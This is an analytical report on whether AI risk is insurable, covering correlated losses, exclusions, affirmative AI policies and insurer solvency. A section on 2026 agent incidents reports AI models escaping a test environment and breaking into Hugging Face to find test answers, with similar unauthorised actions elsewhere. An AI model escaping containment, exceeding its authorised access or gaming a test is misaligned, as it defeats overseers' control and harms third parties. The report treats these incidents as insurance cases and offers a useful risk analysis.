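Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss. It can expect 100 claims a year, costing $100 million. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation of the number of claims is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10. In 99.5% of years, the number of claims will be no more than 2.58 standard deviations above average. To meet the 99.5% standard in European law, the insurer therefore needs about $26 million on top of the expected loss.

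Now suppose all 10,000 customers use the same AI model, and the 1% is the chance that a fault in the model hits them all. The expected loss is still $100 million, or $10,000 per policy, but in one year out of 100 the insurer owes $10 billion. It needs $9.9 billion in capital on top of the expected loss, about 380 times as much as before. If investors want an extra 5% a year on this capital, the insurer pays them $130 per policy when losses are independent and $49,500 per policy when losses share a cause.

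Most real risks lie between these extremes, but even a correlation too small to notice can undo much of the benefit of pooling. Kousky and Cooke (2009), in *The Unholy Trinity*, give a formula for this. If any two policies have a correlation of ρ, the total claims on two separate groups of N policies have a correlation of

Nρ / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

If the losses on any two policies have a correlation ρ of 0.01, the total losses of two insurers with 100 policies each have a correlation of 0.5. With 10,000 policies each, the correlation is 0.99. The two insurers' bad years then almost coincide, so neither can do much to reinsure the other.

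American flood claims become more correlated when counties are pooled into larger groups. The average correlation between two randomly chosen counties was 0.04, and for 91% of pairs it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The average was 0.23 between random groups of 100 counties and 0.71 between groups of 500.

Kousky and Cooke also compared the resulting price with what customers would pay. In their example, 10,000 homeowners each have a 1% chance of losing $10,000. An insurer that raised all its money from premiums would have to charge $126 a year if the losses were independent, but $911 if every pair of losses had a correlation of 0.1. They estimate that a cautious homeowner with $20,000 in wealth would pay up to about twice the expected loss for the first dollar of cover. Solving their equation for full cover gives a maximum premium of about $138.

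But an insurer can raise capital from investors instead of collecting it all from customers. If it pays them an extra 5% a year, the $911 premium falls to about $139, almost exactly what the homeowner would pay. The true price is probably higher, because the calculation assumes that total claims follow a bell curve, which understates losses in the worst years when claims are correlated. Even so, correlation alone may weaken a market without destroying it.

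### Losses with no average

These calculations also assume that the insurer knows how large each loss can be. If the tail is fat enough, the average loss is infinite. Kousky and Cooke's working definition of a fat tail is a power law, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is kx^(−α) for large x, where k and α are positive constants. A smaller α means a fatter tail. The variance is infinite if α is 2 or less, and the mean is also infinite if α is 1 or less.

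Suppose every serious AI accident costs at least $1 million, and the chance that it costs more than x million dollars is 1/x. One accident in ten then costs more than $10 million, and one in a million costs more than $1 trillion. Accidents costing $1 million to $10 million add about $2.3 million to the average cost. Accidents costing $10 million to $100 million add the same amount, because they are ten times as expensive and a tenth as common. Every further tenfold range adds another $2.3 million, so the average is infinite.

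An insurer facing such losses can't rely on its records of past claims. Their average is always finite, but it tends to rise as claims accumulate, because eventually one claim is far larger than all the earlier ones. Actual losses are limited by how much the world has to lose, but the largest could still far exceed the insurer's capital.

A policy limit makes the risk much easier to price. If the insurer pays at most $10 million per accident, its average payment is $3.3 million. Raising the limit to $1 billion increases the average payment only to $7.9 million. An insurer can price limited cover for a risk with no finite average loss, provided it knows roughly how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. The customer, or the customer's victims, bear any loss above the limit.

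Pooling losses does not thin the tail of their distribution when the variance is infinite. To see which American losses have this problem, Kousky and Cooke added up claims from 1980 to 2006 across random groups of counties. The tail of crop insurance payments became noticeably thinner in groups of ten counties, but flood claims, adjusted for local incomes, kept much the same fat tail even in groups of 50.

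Losses sometimes have a fat tail because of how many people are exposed rather than because of the hazard itself. Kousky and Cooke found that deaths from American natural disasters have a very fat tail when counted by county, but not when divided by each county's population. The deadliest disasters struck places with many people. AI losses could follow the same pattern if more businesses come to depend on each model, even if faults get no worse. In that case, spreading customers across more models would reduce the largest losses.

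### Losses that coincide only in the worst years

In Florida, river floods often come without much wind, and many windstorms cause little flooding, but a severe hurricane brings both. Kousky and Cooke compared wind claims on the state's insurer of last resort with federal flood claims from 2002 to 2006, and found that the highest wind and flood claims tended to occur together. They call this tail dependence, defined formally as the probability that one loss exceeds its r-th percentile given that another exceeds its own, as r approaches 100.

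An insurer can easily miss tail dependence because ordinary correlation does not measure it. Two losses that follow a joint normal distribution can have a correlation of 0.9 and no tail dependence. In one of Kousky and Cooke's simulations, pairs of losses had a correlation of only 0.02 and a plot of them showed no pattern, but when Kousky and Cooke compared sums of 40 such losses, the extreme totals clearly clustered together.

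Tail dependence can also connect different lines of insurance. After Hurricane Katrina, insurers received many claims on cargo, cars, floating casinos, workers' compensation and life insurance, including some lines that earlier catastrophes had barely affected. An insurer that had set aside capital for each line separately would have underestimated its losses in its worst year.

### Why insurers may not share the risk

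Insurers may refuse to share catastrophe risks even when the catastrophes are independent and the industry has enough capital. In *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets*, Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden attribute this to heavy-tailed losses combined with limited liability (an insurer's owners can lose no more than they have invested).

A simplified example shows how the trap can work. Suppose several insurers each have $1.2 billion in capital and a 1% yearly chance of a $5 billion catastrophe. An insurer on its own fails in 1% of years. If two insurers split their losses evenly, either catastrophe costs each $2.5 billion, so both fail in about 2% of years. In a pool of four, all fail in almost 4% of years. But in a pool of five, a catastrophe costs each insurer only $1 billion, so they survive unless two strike in the same year, which happens about once in a thousand years.

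Everyone would be safer in a pool of five, but the first few insurers to join would be in more danger than before, so each may sensibly wait for the others. Limited liability makes waiting more attractive because the owners of a lone insurer lose only their $1.2 billion, and its customers bear the other $3.8 billion. Ibragimov and colleagues suggest that a central agency could help coordinate the insurers.

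Coordination would achieve less if insurers already held the same risks. Suppose ten insurers each have $5 billion of AI exposure, spread evenly across three model providers, and each provider has a 1% yearly chance of a fault that affects all its customers. One fault would cost each insurer about $1.7 billion and ruin all ten. This would happen in about 3% of years, and the insurers could not reduce this risk by exchanging exposures.

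*Catastrophe Insurance, Capital Markets and Uninsurable Risks*, by Jaffee and Russell, attributes private insurers' reluctance to cover catastrophes to the difficulty of holding capital from one year to the next. Premiums arrive steadily, while catastrophe losses arrive all at once. A coastal insurer that collects $50 million a year would need 100 years without a storm to save $5 billion, ignoring interest. Accounting rules stop it from setting up a reserve for a storm that has not happened, so its savings count as profit. If that profit were taxed at 20%, the insurer could save only $40 million a year and would need 125 years. A company with billions in cash may also attract a takeover, and the new owner could spend the money.

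On this view, catastrophe cover can be scarce even when investors have plenty of money. The timing problem is probably worse for AI. Hurricanes will still be a risk in fifty years, so a slowly growing fund can eventually be useful. An insurer covering AI may face its largest loss in the second or third year, so it would need most of its capital from the start.

### How AI compares with the criteria

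*Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) grades generative AI against Berliner's insurability criteria, on a three-level scale from minimal problems to a violation of traditional insurability. The worst problems were the maximum possible loss, the average loss and information asymmetry. The authors acknowledge that the grades are subjective.

**Estimating the risk** is difficult because the technology changes faster than claims accumulate. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months. At that rate, it grows eightfold during a one-year policy and about 500-fold in three years. According to EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026), past losses will probably be a weak guide to the most important future ones. Lawsuits delay claims data further, because courts may take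 years to decide what an accident cost.

Records suggest that AI failures are becoming rarer per use but more expensive. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, found that an index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while an index of usage grew about 350% a year, so incidents per use fell by about 80% over the period. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy and cover too short a period to support strong conclusions.

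The largest losses appear to have grown. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot described a refund policy that did not exist, and the airline later had to pay a customer. In 2025, a solar company sued Google, alleging that it had lost contracts worth tens of millions of dollars because of false statements in Google's AI search results. Less frequent losses lower the expected loss, but more severe losses require an insurer to hold more capital for each policy.

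**Independence** is probably the hardest criterion for AI to meet. Three model providers are behind more than 80% of deployments, and three cloud companies supply roughly 60% of the computing infrastructure, so a failure at one of them could affect many customers at once. Customers using different models could still have losses at the same time if attackers found a weakness that all the models shared. A court ruling could make thousands of businesses liable at once, even if their AI systems were working as before. AI agents from different companies could also trigger harmful reactions in one another, as trading programs have done in stock market crashes.

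Some features of the industry reduce these dangers. Many application developers keep a backup model from another provider, and providers sell several families of models that fail in different ways. Backups help when a model stops working, because software can detect the failure and switch. They help less when a model keeps running but gives plausible wrong answers, which Trout and colleagues note AI agents often do. Rapid updates remove old faults quickly but can introduce new ones to every customer at once.

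Hidden information causes two problems for insurers. Moral hazard occurs when customers take less care because they have insurance. Adverse selection occurs when the riskiest customers are the most likely to buy. Suppose half of an insurer's potential customers are careful and have an expected AI loss of $5,000, while the other half are careless and have an expected loss of $15,000. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it might charge everyone $10,000. The careful customers may then decline to buy, leaving the insurer with expected claims of $15,000 for every $10,000 it collects.

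Companies at higher risk may be more likely to seek AI cover. Jia and colleagues surveyed 600 people involved in buying insurance for their companies, and found more interest in AI cover among companies that used AI heavily or had suffered severe failures. Underwriters may also be too trusting of their policyholders. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The two surveys covered different companies, so some of the gap may come from insurers choosing safer customers.

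Inspections can reduce adverse selection. When researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from similarly capable models made by different companies, the results varied greatly, apparently because some models had better safeguards. An insurer that ran the same test could charge less to the companies with better safeguards.

**Affordability** depends on how much of the risk insurers take. More than two-thirds of the companies in Jia and colleagues' survey would pay at least 10% more in premiums for AI cover, though fewer than 40% of the smallest would. On a $50,000 premium, an extra 10% is $5,000, which could pay for cover against an AI agent's ordinary mistakes but is only a tenth of the capital charge for the shared fault in the earlier example. Insurers can therefore sell cover for separate accidents while excluding failures at model providers, which leaves customers without cover for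 the losses most likely to hit many of them at once.

The legal and public policy criteria are easier to meet. Insurers can exclude deliberate harm, as liability policies commonly do, and still cover negligence. Unclear copyright and liability law is a more serious problem because insurers must estimate how future courts will rule as well as how often AI will fail.

### The CrowdStrike outage

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed Windows computers around the world and cost tens of billions of dollars. The outage is a useful test of how insurers cope with a shared technological fault. No attacker was involved, and the customers had little in common except the software.

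Insurers generally pay 1 to 10% of cyber losses. If they paid the same share here, a $20 billion outage would have cost them between $200 million and $2 billion, at most an eighth of the world's yearly cyber premiums. Insurers could absorb that easily, mainly because businesses bore most of the loss themselves. If the outage had been fully insured, it would have cost insurers more than a year's premiums.

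A faulty AI model might be harder to spot than a crashed computer, so the damage could grow for weeks before the provider withdrew the model.

### Modelling AI accumulation

The analytics company CyberCube and the broker Gallagher Re have published analyses of accumulation risk from AI. Both companies sell services to insurers, so they have an interest in convincing insurers that the problem is serious and requires outside help.

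In *AI Catastrophe Risk*, Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum set out CyberCube's approach, which groups possible losses into six types of event. Real cases of most of these types have already occurred.

| Family of events | Example |
|---|---|
| Legal exposure from a model's design | Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books |
| Bad information that a person acts on | Deloitte's partial refund for a report to the Australian government with invented citations |
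| Bad decisions by an AI system | An OpenAI agent that broke into another company's systems during a test |
| Physical harm | A $243 million verdict over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot |
| Attacks that use or exploit AI | The theft of about $25.6 million from the engineering firm Arup through a deepfake video call |
| Failure in the AI supply chain | The withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 model |

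Together, these families could produce claims under cyber, professional liability, general liability, product liability and directors' insurance. Laux and colleagues therefore argue that no single type of policy can cover all AI risk. Their framework could help an insurer find tail dependence that it would miss if each department looked only at its own policies.

Most of the examples, however, involved one company or a few victims. The withdrawal of Fable 5 is closer to an accumulation event, because every business that depended on the model lost access at the same time, even though the model had not broken down. Anthropic released it in June 2026, and the American government forced it offline after three days. It returned on 1 July with new safeguards. Customers had little time to become dependent on it, so forcing an established model offline could cause much larger losses.

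In a white paper that Bolivar describes in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, Gallagher Re similarly warns that a flaw in a widely used model could cause losses across industries and countries, without the limits in place and time that a natural catastrophe usually has. It considers this risk hard to model with existing methods.

Neither CyberCube's framework nor Bolivar's account of the white paper estimates the probability or size of a loss. Both help an insurer identify what could go wrong, but an insurer needs those estimates to set a premium or decide how much capital to hold. A catastrophe model like those used for hurricanes could supply them, but only if its assumptions were sound.

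Suppose an insurer assumes a 2% yearly chance of a serious fault at one provider. It also assumes that 40% of its 10,000 customers use that provider and that a quarter of those would lose $1 million each. The fault would cost $1 billion, for an expected loss of $20 million a year. But if 80% of customers actually used the provider, half of those suffered losses, and the yearly chance of a fault were 10%, the expected loss would be $400 million a year.

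Insurers could improve some of these figures fairly soon, for example by asking customers which models they use, though Trout and colleagues say that nobody systematically tracks how many AI agents depend on the same providers, clouds and data sources. Laux and colleagues point out that an outside scan can show that a company uses Claude, but can't easily show whether Claude drafts emails or approves payments. The probability of the fault will be harder to estimate because so few serious faults have occurred.

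### Can tests replace loss history?

Trout and colleagues argue that insurers can cover an AI system without waiting for a long record of claims, by testing the system first and using the scores in place of some of the missing loss data. Cyber insurers can similarly hire people to try to break into a customer's network before covering it. Trout's employer would benefit if insurers accepted this method.

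Their main precedent is nuclear power. In the 1970s, insurers had very little accident data but estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 reactor-years. A government report from the period estimated once in 20,000 reactor-years. For a fleet of 100 reactors, that is the difference between an incident every four years and one every 200 years. A later study found that the insurers' estimate was the right order of magnitude. The insurers had engineers who inspected the plants, which probably made their estimate more accurate.

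An insurer can test an AI agent thousands of times at little cost, which it can't do with a reactor. Suppose a customer service agent wrongly grants a $200 refund in 10 of 10,000 trials. If it handles a million requests a year, the insurer can expect about 1,000 wrongful refunds, costing $200,000. The estimate is reliable only if the trials resemble real requests and the agent behaves the same way in testing as in use. The insurer would also need to repeat the trials after each major update, but it wouldn't have to wait years for claims data.

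Tests are much less informative about the shared fault. Ten thousand trials of a model provide a lot of evidence about how that version handles ordinary requests, but almost none about the chance that its provider will release a disastrous update next year, because every trial uses the same version from the same provider. The correlation that makes pooling ineffective also makes the trials a poor substitute for independent experience.

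Testing may still reduce the risk, even if insurers can't use it to price that risk exactly. If a test finds a flaw in a model, the provider can fix it for every customer. Unlike a hurricane model, a good AI test can sometimes prevent the loss it was meant to estimate. This gives insurers a reason to pay for joint testing, though each would prefer that its rivals paid.

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose scenario estimates as another substitute for loss history. Since 2017, the US Treasury has required most insurers that sell terrorism cover to estimate what an imagined attack would cost them. The 2026 scenario combines a hijacked cargo plane exploding over data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. An earlier scenario with attacks on nuclear power plants produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion. The whole terrorism insurance programme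 costs the government only $4 to $7 million a year to run.

A similar exercise for AI could ask every insurer what it would owe if a leading model corrupted its customers' records for two days. The answers would show whether insurers had unknowingly covered the same accident under several types of policy. They would also help estimate the maximum possible loss, one of the criteria that AI meets worst.

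The exercise would not show how likely the accident was. If the industry stood to lose $50 billion, its expected annual loss would be $50 million if the annual odds were 1 in 1,000, and $1 billion if they were 1 in 50. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that AI catastrophes could be far larger and less predictable than most terrorist attacks, and that one could set off others. They reply that terrorism also seemed uninsurable in 2001 and now has a working insurance market. But the federal government backs that market, so its success doesn't prove that scenarios alone can persuade private insurers to take on a risk.

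## What insurers now cover and exclude for AI

Insurers already carry a lot of AI risk, mostly through what they call silent coverage, where a policy neither names nor excludes the risk. Affirmative coverage names the risk expressly. Since 2025, many insurers have prepared to exclude AI from their ordinary policies, while a few have begun to sell affirmative AI coverage with low limits.

### One accident under three policies

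Suppose a software company uses an AI agent to manage a frozen food distributor's computers. The agent, instructed to free up storage space, deletes the distributor's stock records and switches off the program that controls the freezers. The distributor spends $2 million restoring its data, loses $3 million in sales and throws away $1 million of food, then sues the software company for all $6 million.

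The software company has three policies, and none mentions AI. Its professional liability policy covers customers' financial losses from mistakes in its work, so it best fits the $5 million of data costs and lost sales. The insurer might object that the policy covers mistakes by the company's staff, and that no staff made this one. The company could reply that its staff were responsible for choosing and supervising the agent.

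General liability insurance covers injuries and damage to physical property, so it might pay for the food. It probably won't pay for the records, because the standard American policy does not treat electronic data as physical property. Coverage for the food is also uncertain, because general liability policies for technology companies often exclude mistakes in professional services, and professional liability policies often exclude property damage. Neither policy may end up paying the $1 million.

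The company's cyber policy covers break-ins and data breaches, but the distributor had given the agent access, so it didn't break in. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a review written with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs. The review advises companies to check how their cyber and professional policies define a "user". If the word means only an employee or a contractor, the policy may not cover what an agent does.

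With silent policies, the company would probably recover most of the $5 million after an argument, and perhaps the $1 million. If all three policies excluded AI, it would have to pay the whole $6 million itself. An affirmative policy that covered agents' mistakes up to $25 million would pay the full amount, less any deductible.

The software company could recover very little from the model's developer. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and CSIS reports that other developers offer comparable terms. If the company had paid $60,000 in that time, it could recover at most 1% of its loss. The main exception is intellectual property claims, for which the large developers promise to cover their customers.

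CSIS cites an estimate by Trout and colleagues that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in silent coverage. CSIS thinks there is general agreement that today's policies cover AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a more cautious view, that silent wording could lead to disputed claims. An insurer can agree that its policy covers AI in general and still contest a particular claim, so the two views are compatible.

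### What happened with silent cyber cover

Insurers faced a similar problem with cyberattacks. In June 2017, attackers hid destructive software, later named NotPetya, in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. NotPetya spread to companies around the world. The American drug company Merck estimated its losses at about $1.4 billion.

Merck claimed on its property insurance, which covered all risks except those the policies excluded. The policies did not exclude cyberattacks, but many of the insurers refused to pay. They cited an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents, because the American and British governments had blamed the Russian military for NotPetya.

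A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in December 2021, and an appeals court agreed in May 2023. The judges held that the exclusion applied to military action, which did not include an attack through commercial accounting software. The trial judge noted that insurers knew about cyberattacks and could have changed the wording but had not. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, six and a half years after the attack.

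Courts usually resolve an unclear exclusion in the customer's favour, so an insurer that wants to avoid a new risk has to exclude it explicitly. Merck's insurers had collected no premium for cyberattacks and presumably set aside no capital for them, but they could not avoid the claims by reading an old exclusion broadly. The unclear wording also hurt Merck, which spent years in court over money it needed in 2017.

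In 2019 Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, told its insurers to make clear in each policy whether it covered cyber losses, starting with property policies from January 2020. In 2022 it told them that, from March 2023, specialist cyber policies must exclude certain state-backed attacks, including those that significantly impair a state's ability to function.

The newer wording mentions the risk explicitly, but insurers and policyholders can still dispute whether a government was behind an attack and how badly the attack impaired a country. The evidence of a government's role is often secret. NotPetya did severe damage in Ukraine and much less to the United States as a whole, so whether such an exclusion would apply to Merck's losses in New Jersey could depend on which version its policy used.

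AI raises similar problems with words such as "user", "error" and "generative". If an insurer relies on old definitions, a court may read them the way the New Jersey judges read "warlike".

### The exclusions of 2025 and 2026

Many American insurers use standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk. ISO's three exclusions for generative AI took effect in January 2026 as optional additions to general liability policies. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) includes Verisk's description of each.

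| Form | What it removes, if generative AI caused it | Effect on the freezer claim |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation | Removes any cover for the $1 million of food |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | None |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work | None, unless the company is relying on that cover |

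Even the broadest of these forms removes at most $1 million of the $6 million, because the rest is not a general liability loss. To exclude the rest, the professional liability insurer would have to add its own exclusion.

W.R. Berkley, an American insurer, proposed one of the broadest AI exclusions, which bars coverage for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products and services that incorporate it. Suppose an accountant makes an ordinary mistake in a tax return, and the client's lawsuit wrongly alleges that the firm used AI to prepare it. The insurer could refuse to defend the firm based on that allegation alone. A plaintiff's lawyer who wants the insurer to pay therefore has a good reason to leave AI out of the lawsuit, but may be unable to if AI contributed to the harm.

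More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS, and state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests by April. The insurers that filed include Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG and Tokio Marine. Approval lets an insurer use an exclusion, but it may never do so. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. Alana McMullin, a lawyer whom Jergler interviewed, thinks insurers will probably go on to use the exclusions.

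Some insurers instead use a sub-limit, which covers AI losses but caps the payout at a small fraction of the policy's full limit. If the software company had $10 million of professional cover with a $500,000 sub-limit for AI, it would have to pay $5.5 million of the $6 million claim itself.

CSIS also illustrates the retreat with a grid that the Geneva Association adapted from work by Aon. The grid compares 14 kinds of AI loss with eight types of business insurance. Of the 112 combinations, 90 are excluded, 9 have limited cover and 13 have cover readily available. These figures overstate the retreat, because many of the 90 were probably never covered. Insurance against employment lawsuits, for example, doesn't pay for patent infringement, whether or not AI is involved. It matters more whether each kind of loss is covered by at least one type of policy, and some AI losses are covered by none.

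### Marsh's objection

John Doyle, the chief executive of Marsh, one of the world's largest insurance brokers, criticised broad AI exclusions in October 2026. He told analysts that they could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). He also said that AI had led to very few claims so far.

AI is often one more way for a familiar loss to happen, and Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, said it would be impossible to separate AI from the other causes. In the freezer example, an old backup alarm might also have failed to sound. A policy without an AI exclusion would cover the spoiled food whether the agent or the alarm was more to blame. With an exclusion, the company and its insurer would have to argue over which was more to blame, and the company might wait years for the money, as Merck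 did.

Studer also described a second category, in which AI exposes gaps in existing products, which insurers could adapt. Marsh isn't sure there is a third category of risks unique to AI.

Marsh is paid to arrange cover for businesses, so it would be expected to want broad policies. Its argument is still good for ordinary accidents. It is weaker for a fault that hits thousands of customers at once, because the number of claims then threatens the insurer, even if each is a familiar kind of loss. Doyle conceded this point by saying that Marsh wanted to understand better how these risks aggregate.

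### What insurers will sell

Affirmative AI cover comes mainly from specialists, some of them start-ups that sell policies on behalf of larger insurers. CSIS describes the main products.

| Seller | What it covers | Reported limit per customer |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure, since 2018) | An AI system performing worse than an agreed level | Not reported |
| Armilla AI, backed by Lloyd's insurers | Underperformance, false statements by AI, breaches of regulation | $25 million |
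| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | Businesses with AI products, such as the voice company ElevenLabs | $50 million |
| Testudo (since January 2026) | Lawsuits against medium and large businesses that use generative AI | Not reported |
| AXA XL (since October 2024) | Poisoned training data, infringement of usage rights, breaches of the EU's AI Act | Not reported |
| CFC (since June 2026) | AI risks named in seven of its existing products | Not reported |

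Munich Re's product is the easiest to price. The insurer and customer might agree that a mortgage-screening tool should make mistakes in no more than 2% of cases, and the policy pays if the rate is 5%. Munich Re tests the tool first, and nobody has to prove negligence afterwards. But this works only where someone can define and count mistakes, which is harder for an agent that does many different jobs.

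AXA XL covers only companies that develop or run their own generative models, not businesses that use an outside service such as ChatGPT. This restriction makes sense for AXA XL because an insurer can inspect a customer's own model much more easily than one the customer rents. But it leaves out most of the businesses that use AI, most likely including the software company with the freezer claim.

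Limits of $25 million to $50 million are enough for many single accidents. The $20 billion faulty update, for example, would cost 4,000 businesses an average of $5 million each, well within a $25 million limit. The risk to an insurer would be covering many of those businesses at once, since 200 average claims would cost it $1 billion.

### What the AI companies hold

The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, arranged by Aon. Another source disputed the figure. Even the full $300 million would cover only 1.5% of the $20 billion accident. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said the insurance industry did not yet have enough capacity for AI model providers.

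Anthropic has already lost five times as much in its $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books. Insurance did not pay the full amount, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

Anthropic plans to sell shares and filed a draft prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. In it, the company warns investors that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents, as quoted in Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). Anthropic adds that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

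Companies list remote dangers in a prospectus partly to prevent shareholders from later suing them for failing to disclose those dangers, so the warning is not an estimate of how likely such an incident is. But the point about capacity is correct for the largest losses, such as $1.6 trillion from an engineered pandemic.

For smaller losses, Anthropic's own money matters much more than its insurance. It has about $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, enough to pay for the $20 billion accident six times. But that money isn't reserved for disasters. The company has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, and a serious accident could drive away the customers and investors it needs to pay for that. Its cash would cover 8% of the damage from the pandemic, and Anthropic would be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages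 it might owe.

OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored setting up a captive, an insurer that a company owns and uses to cover its own risks. A captive can set money aside and may give its owner access to reinsurance. But until it buys reinsurance, it only moves money from one part of the company to another. If Anthropic put $5 billion into a captive and then lost $5 billion, its shareholders would bear the whole loss, as they would without the captive.

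Contracts protect the developers from much of the $20 billion. The 4,000 businesses are customers, and under terms like OpenAI's, each could recover at most a year's fees if the courts enforced the cap. The cap does not apply to third parties, because they have not agreed to it. Victims of a pandemic would be third parties, as was the first well-known victim of an escaped AI agent.

### The agent incidents of 2026

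On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an intruder had spent most of four days in its systems. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that the intruder was a group of its own AI models. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills with their safeguards switched off. The models escaped the test environment through an unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find the answers to the test.

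Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI. It asked OpenAI for a full record of what the agents did and $100 million in computing power to help defend the wider community, and OpenAI had not agreed to this when CSIS wrote. In August, Meta disclosed a similar escape, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models took unauthorised actions on the internet in 10 of 122 test runs.

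A cyber policy is better suited to a case like this than to the freezer accident. To Hugging Face, the agent was an outside intruder that broke in and stole passwords. Cyber insurance is meant to cover this, and it makes little difference whether the intruder was human. It is less clear whether OpenAI's policies would cover its liability for an attack that none of its staff ordered.

ISO confirmed on 10 July that it was drafting exclusions for agentic AI, six days before Hugging Face's disclosure, so the incidents did not start the move towards excluding agents. The drafting suggests that ISO doubts whether its generative AI forms deal adequately with agents. The incidents may have made insurers keener to use the new forms. According to Saini, analysts were still unsure in October how the definitions in existing policies applied to rogue agents.

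Insurers may change their prices before they change their policy wording. Cyber insurers have assumed that sophisticated attacks are expensive to carry out. That expense used to protect small businesses, which were not worth the trouble of attacking. In July, the security company Sysdig described the first ransomware attack in which an AI agent did everything except choose the target. If such attacks become cheap, insurers will need to charge small businesses more, even if the policies never mention AI.

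### Reinsurance treaties

It is harder to tell how reinsurers treat AI, because treaties are private contracts and do not appear in the state filings that reveal insurers' exclusions. CSIS lists treaty wordings among the places where the industry is deciding the limits of AI cover, but does not say how many treaties exclude AI.

An insurer could lose heavily if its reinsurance treaty excludes AI but its own policies don't. Suppose the treaty covers up to $300 million of losses above the first $200 million, and a faulty model leads to $400 million of claims under policies that don't mention AI. If the treaty doesn't mention AI either, the reinsurer owes $200 million, though it may dispute whether the claims arose from one event. If the treaty excludes AI, the insurer bears the full $400 million. Insurers therefore have a strong reason to exclude AI as soon as their reinsurers do, even if they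 would rather keep covering their customers.

Reinsurance is plentiful and getting cheaper, so insurers are probably well placed to resist such exclusions in January 2027. One large loss could quickly change that.

### Solvency against the gap

Silent coverage can endanger an insurer that never decided to take AI risk. Suppose an insurer has $1 billion in capital and 20,000 professional liability policies, each with a $1 million limit. If a fault in a popular model causes a full loss at 3% of those customers, the insurer owes $600 million. If such a fault has a 1% chance of happening each year, the insurer should have charged each customer about $300 a year for the expected loss and another $1,500 for the capital needed to cover it, at 5% a year, but it charged nothing for this risk. After such a loss, all 20,000 customers, including those that don't use AI, would depend on an insurer that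 has lost more than half its capital.

An exclusion protects the insurer, but the 600 customers still lose $1 million each. Some would go bankrupt, and the people they had harmed might get nothing. The exclusion also leaves customers to estimate their own risk, which most are less able to do than an insurer.

CSIS argues that exclusions will slow the adoption of AI because, for many businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. The evidence for this is thin so far. Trout and colleagues cite surveys in which over 90% of business leaders wanted insurance tailored to AI and about 60% had deliberately slowed the introduction of AI because they worried about errors. But a company can worry about errors whether or not it has insurance, and many of the exclusions are not yet in use.

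The data on losses doesn't settle the argument either. The cumulative number of American lawsuits involving generative AI grew almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025, though from a very small base, according to Testudo, which sells insurance against them. Marsh has seen few claims, but lawsuits take years, so seeing so few claims in 2026 is only mildly reassuring.

Defenders of exclusions can point to cyber insurance, where insurers took about 20 years to remove the risk from ordinary policies and then build a separate product. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, in a 2025 study that CSIS discusses, conclude that the product did little to improve security, because insurers competed on price and rarely enforced their requirements. Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* warns that the same approach may not work for AI. One possible reason,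 based on Studer's argument, is that a cyberattack is usually a distinct event, while AI is becoming part of ordinary work, so a policy that excludes everything involving AI may soon cover very little.

Silent coverage, where a policy doesn't mention AI but may still cover losses from it, is probably the worst option for both sides, since the customer can't rely on it and the insurer hasn't charged for it. A clear exclusion at least lets the customer look for cover elsewhere. Insurers can't price faults that many customers share, but the broadest exclusions go too far by also removing cover for ordinary mistakes, which insurers could price.

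Trout and colleagues recommend a narrower approach. Insurers would explicitly cover AI but, for now, exclude failures at model providers. Regulators would set a date for ending silent coverage, much as Lloyd's did for cyber. The software company could then insure against its freezer accident at a reasonable price. The $20 billion update would have no private insurance unless someone outside the ordinary insurance market put up the capital.

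## Catastrophe bonds, and the proposal to issue them for AI

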